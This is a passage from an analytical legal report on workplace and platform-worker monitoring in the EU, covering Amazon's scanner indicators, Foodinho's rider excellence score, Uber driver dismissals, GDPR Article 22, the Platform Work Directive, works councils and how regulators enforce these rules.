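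Some of this is persuasive, especially the point about openness, but the court combined two purposes that require different data. To prevent goods from piling up, Amazon needs current information, and it could often use team figures. To judge whether someone deserves a promotion, it needs that person's history. The first purpose is urgent and justifies real-time collection, while weekly summaries would probably be enough for the second, as the CNIL later concluded in France. By treating both as reasons for the same continuous record, the court made the record look more necessary than it was.

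The claim that the scanners do not record movements is also true only in a narrow sense, because a minute-by-minute log of which item a worker put on which shelf shows roughly where she was and when she stopped. The Hanover judges were much less concerned about this than the Federal Labour Court had been about the workload statistics in its 2017 ruling.

The court also heard employees as witnesses, some of whom supported Amazon. They did not find the recording a considerable burden, accepted that the warehouse needed it, and valued objective feedback and fair decisions about staff. DFN remarks that the people whose data were collected apparently did not see themselves as victims.

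The workers' testimony in favour of monitoring deserves some weight. A worker whose supervisor has favourites may well prefer to be judged by a number, and a regulator should have good reasons for protecting people from something they want. But witnesses who still work for a company may hesitate to criticise it in court, for much the same reason that workers cannot freely consent to monitoring. People who left because of the pace were also less likely to be heard. In France, by contrast, the CNIL had received complaints from several employees.

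Barbara Thiel, the commissioner at the time, was not convinced by the judgment. In LfD Niedersachsen's *Urteil zur Beschäftigtendatenerhebung bei Amazon Winsen* (2023), the office's statement on the case, she maintained that the pressure to adapt and perform outweighed Amazon's economic interest. She did agree with the court that Germany urgently needed clearer legislation on employee data.

The legal basis of the Hanover ruling became doubtful seven weeks later. The court had relied on section 26 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which allows employers to process data that are necessary for the employment relationship. On 30 March 2023 the CJEU held, in a case about a nearly identical provision in the state of Hesse, that a national rule which merely repeats the GDPR's conditions is not one of the "more specific" rules that Article 88 permits. If section 26 does not qualify for the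 same reason, Amazon will need a legal basis in the GDPR itself. DFN expects that courts could weigh the interests in a comparable way under the GDPR, so the result would not necessarily change. But the judges would have to apply the CJEU's strict reading of "necessary".

The commissioner's office appealed to the Higher Administrative Court in Lüneburg (case 11 LC 105/23). Thiel's successor, Lehmkemper (2024), discussed the appeal alongside the CNIL's €32 million fine in a presentation. LfD Niedersachsen's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025*, does not list the case among its topics, and the appeal still seems to be open.

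The Conseil d'État's ruling does not bind German judges, but it would now support Amazon on measurement and the commissioner on storage. Amazon had asked the Conseil d'État to refer questions to the CJEU, whose answer would have bound courts in both countries. The Conseil d'État refused because it saw no reasonable doubt about what the GDPR means. The wording may have been clear, but the French regulator and the Conseil d'État had just reached opposite results when they applied it to the same three indicators.

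### Screenshots and inactivity in an office

In December 2024, while Amazon's appeal was pending, the CNIL fined a French property company €40,000 over software that measured office work. The company had installed it on some employees' computers to record their working hours and productivity, partly because they worked from home. The software registered inactivity when someone did not type or move the mouse for a set period of three to fifteen minutes. The company could deduct this time from an employee's pay unless the employee justified it or made it up. The software also took regular screenshots, and the company continuously filmed its staff at the office, with sound.

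This is one of the few cases in which a monitoring system's suitability was in doubt. An employee who is on the phone, in a meeting or reading a printed contract is working without touching her computer, so the software did not reliably measure working time. Amazon's scanners measure it more accurately, because workers have to scan the goods they store. The more completely an employer can record each step of a job, the easier it is to show that the monitoring works, which leaves warehouse workers worse off.

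The screenshots raised a different problem because they can include private messages, medical appointments or passwords, none of which an employer needs in order to assess someone's work. A scanner collects nothing comparable, so the Hanover court's distinction between the professional and the private sphere, which helped Amazon, would count just as strongly against the property company.

The CNIL's decision would probably stand even under the Conseil d'État's more lenient approach. An employer could now argue that logging computer inactivity is acceptable if it records only pauses longer than ten minutes and excludes breaks. But the employer would still have to explain why ten minutes without typing suggests a problem, and the screenshots would remain hard to defend. The court accepted Amazon's indicators because they were limited to specific tasks and situations, whereas a screenshot captures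 whatever is open on the screen.

### What Amazon may still do

After the French ruling, Amazon may still record every scan under the worker's name, calculate indicators from the scans, and let supervisors see them in real time and act on them. But it may not keep the details on every worker for a month without showing why it needs them. In practice, the ruling restricts storage and later reuse much more than monitoring.

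It is reasonable to let Amazon monitor work closely if it deletes the detailed records soon afterwards. Managers cannot fix a problem they don't see until the end of the week, and even the CNIL accepted that the company needed precise monitoring of how people handle goods, for quality and safety. Amazon loses little of operational value by deleting the details promptly.

PPC Land reports that French unions have long argued that productivity monitoring makes Amazon's warehouses unhealthy places to work. Restricting storage does little to address that complaint. If a worker hurries because her supervisor can see her current figures, deleting them a week later does not help her. The CNIL tried to address this with its argument about continuous pressure, but the Conseil d'État rejected that part of the decision.

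The storage rule does prevent a manager who has already decided to get rid of someone from searching a month of records for three unexplained pauses to justify it. It also leaves less data for software that looks for patterns over time, for example to predict which workers will slow down or leave. Both risks are serious, and many workers would not notice them until it was too late to object.

The Conseil d'État may also have left the unions grounds for another challenge. It weighed healthy and safe working conditions alongside privacy, so evidence that these indicators cause injuries or stress would be relevant to the balancing. The ruling also depends heavily on how Amazon had set up the system. If the company lowered the threshold for idle time from ten minutes to three, or extended the latency indicator to the whole shift, it could no longer rely on the court's reasons for accepting the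 indicators.

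## Platform workers: when monitoring data become scores and dismissals

In Amazon's French warehouses, a supervisor received the scanner data and decided what to do about them, but delivery and ride-hailing apps often act on monitoring data without a supervisor. Their software records where a courier is, which orders she turns down, how customers rate her and whether her selfie matches her photo. The results determine which shifts she can book and whether she can log in. Policymakers call this algorithmic management, meaning software that does part of a manager's job.

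### How a delivery app builds a score

One of the best-documented examples is the "excellence score" used by Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish delivery group Glovo. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), the Italian data protection authority's second decision against the company, describes how the score worked in early 2023. It covered a rider's last 28 days on the app. In Florence, the number of orders delivered counted for 45%, customer ratings for 33%, work during the busiest hours (usually Saturday and Sunday dinner) for 17%, and missed booked shifts for 5%.

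Foodinho opened new shifts for booking on Mondays and Thursdays at 4 pm, and riders with higher scores could book first. In Rome and Milan some shifts filled up every day, so riders with low scores could not get them.

Foodinho also rescaled every part of the score relative to the other riders in the city. If customer ratings in a city ranged from 4 to 5 out of 5, a 4 became a 0, and a rider with 4.2 got a 1 even though nearly all her customers were satisfied.

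Suppose a rider in Florence has the best ratings in the city and never misses a shift, but looks after her children on weekend evenings. She gets 5 for ratings, 5 for attendance, 0 for busy hours and perhaps 2 for orders, which makes 2.8 overall. A colleague with only 2 for ratings but the top score on everything else gets 4.0. He books shifts before her, so he gets more of the good ones and delivers more orders, which raises his next score. She may keep losing work although nobody has criticised how she does it.

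Such losses are hard to notice. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) gives the examples of Taskrabbit and Upwork, freelance marketplaces where many workers stay for months while invitations from clients gradually stop.

In 2022 Foodinho deactivated 6,369 rider accounts in Italy and temporarily blocked accounts 53,861 times. The software imposed the blocks automatically, for example when a document expired or a rider was carrying too much cash from customers, and staff lifted them once the rider had fixed the problem. Riders who failed or skipped a face check could not book new shifts and risked losing their accounts.

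### Why testing each item separately can miss the effect

An employer or regulator usually applies the proportionality test to one kind of data and one purpose at a time. Most of Foodinho's data would do fairly well on such a test. The company needs a rider's location to send her to a nearby restaurant, and it has to count her orders to pay her. Check-ins show whether enough riders are on the road, and ratings can show that someone is rude or delivers cold food. A regulator could approve all four without considering that Foodinho uses them together to decide who can earn money on Saturday night.

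The Conseil d'État similarly overlooked the combined effect of Amazon's three indicators when it assessed them separately. At Amazon, that effect was pressure on people who had work for the day, whereas a rider with a low score may get no shift at all.

The alternative is to treat the score itself as the measure that needs justifying. Foodinho's aim would be to fill its shifts with reliable riders, and the score presumably helps. Necessity is harder to show, because there are other ways to share out shifts. First come, first served needs hardly any data, but it favours people who are free at 4 pm on a Monday, or who cheat. Foodinho deactivated riders for using bots, which it spotted when someone booked shifts on different days within a second of each other. A lottery among riders who had turned up for their recent shifts would avoid both problems and use only the attendance data. The company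 could object that a lottery doesn't encourage work at busy times, but it could pay more for those hours.

At the balancing step, a court would have to consider the rider's lost income and whether she could realistically have improved her score. A labour court in Palermo considered a similar question in November 2023, although under anti-discrimination law. It found three of the four criteria discriminatory (orders delivered, busy hours and missed shifts) and ordered Foodinho to adopt a plan to remove their effects. The data protection authority also had doubts about the fourth, customer ratings, because customers may rate a rider by how they perceive her.

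### The Italian decisions of 2021

The authority first dealt with Foodinho and its competitor Deliveroo in the summer of 2021. GRC World Forums reports that Deliveroo checked the location of its roughly 8,000 riders every 12 seconds. It also recorded how far they deviated from estimated delivery times, stored their routes for six months, and kept their communications with customer care. The authority found this collection disproportionate and fined Deliveroo €2.5 million.

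At that rate, a four-hour shift produces 1,200 location points. A customer tracking her delivery on a map may benefit from frequent updates, but she has no use for the route six months later. As with Amazon's scanner data, collecting such detail is easier to justify than storing it.

The authority also objected that Deliveroo was not transparent about the algorithms that assigned orders and shifts. JD Supra reports that the company had to start checking periodically whether the algorithms' results were correct.

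The decision against Foodinho came a few weeks earlier. According to Reuters' *Italian watchdog takes aim at delivery firm's gig-worker algorithms* (2021), the company had 19,000 riders in Italy and was fined €2.6 million. Portolano Cavallo's *Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence* reports that productivity on the platform and work at busy times each made up 35% of a rider's excellence score at the time, customer ratings 15%, orders delivered 10% and ratings from business partners 5%. Inside Privacy reports that a second algorithm, called Jarvis, assigned the orders within a shift.

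Foodinho had no procedure for riders to reach a human, give their side or contest the algorithms' decisions. The authority ordered it to create one and to check the accuracy and relevance of its data, and gave it 60 days to make most of the changes, as GRC World Forums reports.

The Court of Milan then annulled the fine as excessive because it came to 7.29% of Foodinho's annual worldwide turnover, according to Portolano Cavallo. A fine above 4% of turnover can still be lawful, because the GDPR's ceiling for serious breaches is €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher. The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court, upheld the authority's appeal in an order that Macchi di Cellere Gangemi's *GDPR* (2023) dates to 22 September. It held that a judge who finds a fine too high may change the amount instead of only annulling it. It sent the case back to be decided again, according to Giustizia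 Insieme's *Sanzioni privacy e poteri del giudice*. These rulings concerned the size of the fine, so they offer Foodinho little support on the score itself.

### A message to a dead rider

On 1 October 2022 Sebastian Galassi, a 26-year-old rider, had a fatal road accident in Florence while delivering an order for Foodinho. An employee disabled his account and picked "other" as the reason, because the company's list of reasons did not include death. The system then automatically sent him a message about the deactivation, which the company called an error.

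After press reports about the message, the authority opened a new investigation and fined Foodinho €5 million in November 2024. It treated the 2021 decision as an aggravating factor because the company had made no significant changes since.

Some of the practices the authority found would have been violations at any employer. The app sent riders' locations to outside companies even when the riders were not working, and until August 2023 even when the app was not open. Foodinho kept chats and recorded phone calls for three years and most other data, including scores, for up to ten. It argued that tax law, social security law and the time limits for lawsuits justified these periods. The authority replied that usefulness alone did not justify storing data, and that the company had to link each period to a specific purpose.

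Other findings concerned how the data affected riders' work. Foodinho had said that it never deactivated riders for declining orders, but its records listed "reassignments" as the reason for some disconnections. According to its training slides, riders who declined every order in a shift also lost their guaranteed place in it. Italian law prohibits delivery platforms from excluding riders or reducing their work because they decline jobs.

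When it was inspected, Foodinho had also not done the analysis that the proportionality test requires for its most important system. Its only impact assessment covered face recognition, which the authority banned because no Italian law authorised it. The company did not produce an assessment of the score and the location tracking until February 2024, and the authority found that this assessment ignored the specific risks of automated decisions.

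The authority ordered Foodinho to let riders reach a human and contest decisions, to train its staff and allow them to overrule the algorithm, and to guard against discriminatory customer ratings. The company also had to turn off location tracking when the app was in the background. These orders are valuable, but they did not ban the score, so a rider who cannot work at weekends would still have a low score after the company had complied with all of them.

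LaPresse (2026) reports that Foodinho's general manager told a Milan court in January 2026 that the company had abolished its incentive system. If that system included the excellence score, the company can evidently deliver food without it, which would have been a strong argument against the score's necessity.

The general manager also said that Foodinho had deleted its past shift data from May 2025 on the instructions of its privacy officer. Four riders were suing for recognition as employees and for back pay since 2019, and the judge had asked for those records. Data protection law hardly required the deletion, since the authority had demanded storage periods that matched the purposes of the data, and the GDPR allows companies to keep data they need for legal claims.

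### When is a decision fully automated?

The data protection authority found in both decisions that Foodinho had breached Article 22 of the GDPR. That article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

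The authority accepted that Foodinho's automated decisions fell under the contract exception and objected only to the missing safeguards. This seems too generous. The exception covers only decisions that are necessary for the contract, so the authority could have asked whether Foodinho needed the score to share out shifts. That would have meant applying a version of the proportionality test.

Companies can also argue that Article 22 does not apply because a human is involved in the process. Foodinho submitted an expert report that counted 198 manual changes to scores and shifts across Italy in one week. The authority considered this far too few for thousands of riders, and noted that changing some scores is different from assigning them. The experts had searched only for account deactivations linked to an operator's email address, so they could not have found any that the system made by itself.

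Uber also relied on human reviewers. Several drivers it had dismissed for alleged fraud sued in Amsterdam, where its European business is headquartered. In 2021 the district court accepted that staff in Uber's risk team had made the decisions, but on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement had been little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what its reviewers were qualified to judge, and nobody had spoken to the drivers in person about the accusations.

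In parallel cases, the court also applied Article 22 to decisions less serious than dismissal. It ordered Uber to explain how it matched drivers with passengers and set fares, and ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain the fraud probability scores and earnings profiles it kept on drivers. The district court had thought that matching a driver with a ride did not affect the driver significantly. But a driver's income consists entirely of such matches, so the appeal court was right not to judge each one separately, even though a single match has little effect.

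The drivers mainly won access to information. Uber argued it had to protect trade secrets, but the court found it disproportionate to leave a dismissal unexplained for that reason. In October 2023 the district court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties because it had still not complied properly.

### Scores from someone else, and the right to an explanation

On 7 December 2023, the CJEU also held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. In this case, which was separate from the one about stored debts, a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision and that it had only supplied a number. The court reasoned that the applicant would then have had no one to turn to, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

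This matters for employers that buy their software. If a vendor rates a company's drivers for risk and the company routinely dismisses those with the worst ratings, the vendor may be making automated decisions under Article 22, even if a manager signs every dismissal letter. It is less clear whether the rating counts as an automated decision if the manager also considers other evidence. The Italian authority cited the ruling in 2024 to support its broad reading of what counts as a decision.

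In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the CJEU ruled on what a person can learn about such a decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. The company could, for instance, tell her how different data would have changed the result. If it claims that the information is a trade secret, it has to show it to the authority or court, which then decides how much she may see.

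Such an explanation would have helped Foodinho's riders, but it would have had to cover more than their own data. Because the company rescaled scores against the rest of the fleet, a rider could improve her ratings and still fall behind if everyone else improved more. She would have needed to know how the rescaling worked and roughly where she stood. She also could not easily contest a bad rating, because the app did not tell her which order it came from.

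Italian unions have also won disputes over access to this kind of information. NIdiL CGIL's *Controvento. Manuale operativo Rider* (2026), a union handbook, lists a Palermo judgment of 15 December 2025 that upheld a finding of anti-union conduct against Glovo over the transparency of its algorithm.

Article 22 restricts decisions made by software alone, including dismissals, while the proportionality test limits the data a company may collect about workers. So a company can satisfy one and breach the other. For example, a careful human reviewer may reach a fair decision using data the company should never have collected.

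### What platforms may no longer collect

The Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) addresses both problems. An EU directive tells member states what their own laws must achieve, and they had until 2 December 2026 to implement this one. Article 7 forbids platforms to use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to:

- process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state
- process data on her private conversations, including those with other workers and their representatives
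- collect data while she is not working or offering to work
- predict whether she will exercise fundamental rights, such as joining a union or taking collective action
- infer sensitive characteristics, such as ethnic origin, migration status, political opinions, health or sexual orientation
- identify her by comparing her biometric data with a database of many people's data.

Under these rules, a platform cannot defend a prohibited practice by showing that it is necessary. The rules also protect self-employed riders and apply from the recruitment stage. Their ban on emotional data is broader than the one in the AI Act because it is not limited to biometric data. It also covers software that guesses a courier's mood from her chat messages.

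The ban on collecting data outside work would have stopped Foodinho's tracking of off-duty riders without any weighing of interests. But the Directive's list of bans does not cover recording a working rider's location every 12 seconds, combining it with customer ratings and using the resulting score to allocate shifts, so the proportionality test must decide whether a platform may do this. The list also does not ban comparing a selfie with the rider's own stored photo, as Foodinho did, so on that point the GDPR as applied in Italy was stricter than the Directive.

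The Directive goes further than Article 22 for the most serious decisions. A human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, so automatic blocks like Foodinho's would no longer be allowed. The platform must give the worker written reasons and, if she asks for a review, reply within two weeks. Its reviewers must have the competence and authority to override the software.

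This rule could still fail if there are too many cases to review properly. If Foodinho kept blocking accounts at its 2022 rate, its staff would have to decide on roughly 148 blocks a day. A few seconds may be enough to check an expired driving licence but not to assess suspected fraud, and overworked reviewers would soon handle fraud cases the way Uber's reviewers did.

Most riders cannot yet rely on any of this. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline* that 23 of the 27 member states missed the deadline, and that unions fear some countries plan to weaken existing labour laws. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) reported in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted laws. The fourth country to meet the deadline appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with them in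 *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*.

About half of the remaining states were debating bills. In early November, *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reported that Germany had no draft and that its upper house had called on the government to present one. The Commission has urged governments to implement the Directive "swiftly, fully and effectively" (*EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, The Brussels Times, 2026), and it can take late states to court. Until Germany implements the Directive, a courier in Berlin generally cannot enforce the new bans against a private platform, because a directive does not bind companies directly. She can still use the GDPR, including Article 22.

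### Plans for everyone else

The Directive also does not cover a warehouse worker or call handler whose employer uses the same kind of software. In December 2025 the European Parliament called on the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for all workers. It wanted the rules to require employers to explain their systems to staff and to have humans make decisions on hiring, dismissal, pay and discipline. It also wanted to ban employers from processing data on workers' emotional state and private communications, and from tracking their location outside working hours.

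The Commission plans to respond by including algorithmic management in a broader law, the Quality Jobs Act. In July 2026 it opened the second round of consultation with unions and employers. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) report in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that Executive Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu hoped the Commission would adopt its proposal, with a chapter on algorithmic management, in early December.

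The two labour lawyers argue that privacy law alone is not enough, since a system can comply with data protection rules and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. They want risk assessments, a ban on intrusive surveillance and independent human review. They also want unions to bargain over how these systems are designed and introduced, because workers who hear about a system shortly before it is installed have no real influence on it. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms in which consulting workers preserved the productivity gains and improved the quality of jobs.

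Collective bargaining would suit a scoring system particularly well. A court can tell Foodinho that its score is discriminatory, but the court is badly placed to decide whether to replace the score with a lottery or with higher pay on Saturdays. Riders could negotiate that with the company if their union is strong enough.

Any new law is years away. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and member states had until December 2026 to implement it. On the same timetable, a law proposed this month would reach workplaces at the end of 2031.

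## Who applies the test, and what happens when it is failed

Suppose an insurer with 400 office staff wants to buy software that flags employees who may be leaking customer data. The insurer has to write an assessment. It may also have to negotiate with staff representatives and later defend the software before a regulator or a labour court.

### The employer's own assessment

The insurer will need an impact assessment, because software that monitors 400 people all day is likely to create a high risk for them. The assessment must describe the processing and its purposes, evaluate its necessity, proportionality and risks, and set out the measures planned against those risks.

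For the leak software, the description would list what the program reads (file copies, log-in times, outgoing email) and who sees the flags. The necessity section would have to explain why blocking large file transfers or limiting who can open customer records isn't enough. The risks would include the program flagging someone because she works late, or showing a manager that she has been writing to a union. The measures could include a second reviewer and early deletion.

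The insurer must also ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one, and must seek the views of staff or their representatives "where appropriate". If the risk stays high despite the safeguards, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts. The Spanish police used this procedure for their biometric entry system.

The people who write the assessment have often already chosen the product, so it would be awkward for them to conclude that the company should not buy it. The data protection officer is supposed to be a check on this, and the GDPR forbids employers from dismissing or penalising officers for doing their job. But officers may not know enough about AI to challenge a supplier. CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) mentions a French survey in which officers expressed a strong need for support and training, and 60% said they were often involved in AI projects.

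The GDPR does not oblige employers to publish their assessments, so it is hard to find out how good they are. Outsiders mostly learn about an assessment after a regulator has found something wrong. Budapest Bank's assessment acknowledged a high risk, but the bank went ahead without working safeguards. Foodinho wrote one for its rider score only after the inspection had begun. These examples are probably worse than average, since a regulator has little reason to publish a decision about a sound assessment. The Platform Work Directive will help a little by requiring platforms to give their assessments to workers' representatives.

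Documenting a monitoring system can also have side effects. For *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners about the records organisations keep to account for their algorithms. They found tensions between what organisations want to record for themselves and what outsiders demand, and some resistance from employees. One of their case studies, built from press reporting, concerns software that checks whether staff come to the office as often as required. To defend such a system, the employer has to record how it sets its thresholds and measures attendance. Employees who see those records can question the thresholds or adapt their behaviour to them. But an employer that wants to prove its monitoring was fair also has a reason to keep more data on the people it monitors.

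### What a works council can do

In Germany, the insurer would probably have to negotiate before it could turn the software on. If its staff have elected a works council, the law gives that council a say over any technical system that can monitor employees' conduct or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. Since 2021 the law has also treated a works council as needing an outside expert to assess AI, so the council doesn't have to argue with the employer about whether it needs one.

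The council has a say over the monitoring system but not over data protection as such. CMS's *EuGH* cites a December 2024 ruling by the higher labour court of Hesse to that effect. This limit matters less in practice than it sounds, because a council bargaining over the leak software can still demand shorter storage, fewer data sources or a ban on using flags in appraisals. A regulator would ask for much the same under the necessity step, and the council can get these changes before the software has flagged anybody.

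A works council also knows which alternatives are realistic. It may know that only 30 of the 400 employees can export customer records, so the insurer does not need to monitor the other 370. A regulator would have trouble finding that out from a document the insurer wrote. But many German workplaces have no works council, and staff in other countries often have only a right to be told about the system.

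### K GmbH: an agreement cannot lower the standard

Because Article 88 of the GDPR lets collective agreements set more specific rules, German employers had often treated an agreement with the works council as a legal basis of its own. This raised the question whether an employer and a works council could agree to something the GDPR would otherwise forbid.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *MK v K GmbH* (2024) concerned personnel software. K GmbH kept its staff data in an SAP program. In 2017 its parent group introduced Workday, a cloud-based system, and K GmbH copied employee data to a server in the United States to test the new system. An agreement with the works council listed the data the company could transfer, including names, start dates, places of work and business contact details. The chairman of the works council said the company also sent his private contact details,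 pay, tax and national insurance numbers, nationality and marital status. He argued that invented data would have been enough for the test.

Germany's Federal Labour Court asked whether a collective agreement has to meet the GDPR's general requirements, and whether judges should defer to the parties' view of what is necessary. There was a decent argument for deference, which Ireland supported. Employers and staff representatives know the workplace far better than a judge, and have usually already balanced their interests.

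The CJEU accepted that the parties are generally well placed to judge whether processing is necessary, but did not allow them to relax the test. An agreement must comply with Articles 5, 6 and 9 of the GDPR, including the requirement of necessity. National courts may review it in full and must disregard any clause they find in breach. The CJEU was particularly concerned about compromises that reduce employees' protection for "economic or practical considerations".

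Suppose the insurer offers everyone two extra days a month of working from home if the works council accepts keystroke logging. Most staff might think that a good bargain, but under *K GmbH* a single employee can still ask a court whether the logging is necessary, and the extra days at home don't make it so. The ruling matters most for people whom the majority can outvote, such as someone whose keystrokes would reveal a disability. The drawback is that a works council has less to bargain with, and an employer gets less legal certainty from reaching an agreement with it.

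Since the ruling also covers Article 9, a company cannot make an unnecessary fingerprint time clock lawful by signing an agreement about it with the works council.

In *8 AZR 209/21*, decided on 8 May 2025, the Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) found that the company had not needed to transfer the additional data. It awarded the employee €200 plus interest and ordered him to pay fourteen fifteenths of the costs of the two appeals. He had asked for €3,000, according to heise online's *Too much data in the cloud*. Bird & Bird's *Germany* raises the question of whether the court missed a chance for a landmark ruling. The award concerned data that went beyond the agreement, so the court did not show how strictly it would review an agreement that the employer had followed.

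### Advice before launch

A regulator can do more good before a system starts than after it has run for years. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the biggest technology companies because their European headquarters are there, has tried early intervention on a large scale. It reports that it dealt with companies on about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, including large language models, facial recognition and agents (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. The scheme aims to influence a product's design before the company processes anyone's data.

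Most of these contacts ended with recommendations, so even firms with large legal departments seldom got everything right by themselves. This is some evidence about the quality of companies' own assessments, and it comes from a less skewed sample than the cases that end in fines.

The authority reviewed OpenAI's impact assessment for ChatGPT Agent and asked for a technical demonstration. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* reports that the authority obtained clearer information for users before the product went live in July 2025. Meta and LinkedIn had to add safeguards when they trained AI on users' data, although the authority has neither approved their processing nor found it compliant.

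Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, writes that 72% of the supervision unit's decisions involved transparency. Some companies had deliberately not informed people, since those who know how a fraud detector works may be able to evade it. The insurer could make the same argument about its leak software. The authority answered that a company cannot make up afterwards for failing to inform people beforehand. The insurer could probably keep its exact thresholds secret, but not the existence of the software or the kinds of data it reads.

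The figure may also reflect a weakness of advice. Regulators and companies can easily agree on a clearer notice, but a recommendation not to build the product is much harder to give in a voluntary scheme. This could explain why transparency predominates, though a simpler explanation is that unclear notices are the most common fault and the easiest to spot.

The Irish experience provides little direct evidence about workers. Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that generative AI made up 79% of the authority's AI work with companies, and those products are mostly for the general public. Ordinary employers also get less of its attention. Arthur Cox counts 1,222 supervision contacts in 2025, of which 498 were with multinational technology companies. William Fry counts 127 with the whole private and financial sector. An employer that buys an AI product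 the authority has already looked at still has to justify its own use of it.

### What workers learn by asking for their data

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles an employee to a copy of her personal data, including any that the monitoring software holds. The employer must normally provide it within a month, but can take two months longer in complex cases. The employee doesn't need a lawyer or a reason to request it.

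Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works for people in a weak position in *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*. Five former content moderators in Kenya and Nigeria sent requests to two outsourcing companies: Teleperformance, which is based in Paris, and Sama, an American company with an office in the Netherlands. They argued that the GDPR covers employers with such links to Europe wherever the workers live. Both companies replied, so no court had to rule on that argument.

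Teleperformance first sent one worker only its data retention policy. It later sent all three former employees a link to their payslips, but two no longer had working logins and the third could not download the files. One never received a contract. Teleperformance's online form did not let them ask for access to their data and a portable copy in the same request, and one reply directed a worker to a broken link. Sama was more forthcoming and sent folders of personal, employment, contract and background-check documents, but one worker's file lacked the payslips, a performance rating and a page of the non-disclosure agreement.

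The documents showed things the workers had not known or could not have proved. One contract described a moderator as a customer service representative. Both companies tied up to 20% of gross monthly pay to targets that the contracts did not specify. One Sama worker found an annual review that rated her performance at zero and gave her a pay rise. The workers also reported that their employers had monitored their performance continuously without ever showing them their scores.

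Teleperformance told one worker that it had held her performance reviews, attendance records, camera footage, access logs and browsing history, but had deleted them. It deletes such data 12 or 20 months after someone's account closes. Deleting old records usually protects workers, but here it also removed the evidence of how closely the company had watched them. An employee who suspects monitoring should therefore ask for her data early, ideally while she still works there, even though asking feels most dangerous then.

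The five workers in the sample had help from a data rights organisation from November 2024 to March 2025. They sent up to three follow-up requests, but only one worker got anything more as a result. A worker acting alone would probably have given up. Uber and Ola drivers won more in Amsterdam, but they had to go to court.

Regulators enforce the right of access. In 2025 the CNIL imposed 14 sanctions for ignoring people's requests to see or delete their data or to object to its use, and the Irish authority reprimanded several organisations over access requests, as William Fry reports. However, a reprimand cannot restore logs that have already been deleted.

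### How often regulators act

A worker who finds something wrong can complain to the data protection authority for free. The most useful figures on what happens next come from France, where the CNIL received 20,150 complaints on all subjects in 2025 and carried out 323 inspections with a staff of 303. The CNIL's *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026) lists 83 sanctions and 143 orders to comply. That is about one sanction for every 240 complaints, although many complaints concern trivial matters or end when the company fixes the problem.

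The CNIL sanctioned 16 organisations that year over video surveillance of employees, nearly a fifth of the total. It treats continuously filming people at a till or in an office as a breach unless there are exceptional circumstances, such as a specific theft problem. Workplace monitoring is therefore a priority in France, but the cases the CNIL describes are about cameras. An inspector can see that a camera points at someone's desk, but needs technical staff and the employer's cooperation to find out what a scoring program does.

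The fines added up to almost €487 million, but two fines over cookies, of €325 million and €150 million, made up all but €12 million of that, so the total is a misleading guide to what an employer risks. The CNIL imposed 67 of the 83 sanctions under a simplified procedure, in which French law caps the fine at €20,000. Most of the 16 camera cases were probably handled under this procedure. The property company that had filmed its staff and taken screenshots paid €40,000. The multi-million fines in employment cases went to a handful of large companies such as Amazon and Foodinho.

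Ireland relies even less on fines for ordinary cases. Its authority received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than the year before, and concluded 11,734, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *‘Unprecedented’ caseload for data watchdog* (2026). William Fry reports that, in the annual report's 15 final decisions, the authority issued a reprimand wherever it found a breach, except in a case against TikTok. The British regulator's order against Serco over its biometric clocks also carried no fine.

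An order can matter more than a fine because it ends the monitoring, but an employer is unlikely to receive one. If the insurer compares the expected fine with what it thinks the leak software will save, it will buy the software.

AI is adding to data protection authorities' workload. The head of the Irish authority said that many people now use AI to write their complaints, which makes them longer and more complicated. The CNIL's AI department had six people, and the authority expects to supervise high-risk AI systems in employment under the AI Act if the French parliament confirms the role. Its president, Marie-Laure Denis, wrote that the new European laws greatly increase the workload without any increase in staff or equipment.

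### Six years

The CNIL took four years from its first inspection to fine Amazon, and the Conseil d'État took another two to rule on the appeal. Amazon could keep running the disputed indicators in the meantime.

K GmbH's employee waited about as long. The processing he complained of ended in early 2019, and he lost in a first court that November and in a second in February 2021. The Federal Labour Court referred questions to the CJEU in September 2022, received the answer more than two years later, in December 2024, and awarded him €200 in May 2025.

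Some of this time is needed for fairness, because a company that faces a fine of €32 million should be able to contest it. But delay is a bigger problem for software than for fingerprint clocks, which stay the same for years. A supplier may update a scoring program several times a year, so judges end up ruling on a version that nobody uses any more, and the employer can argue that the new one is different.

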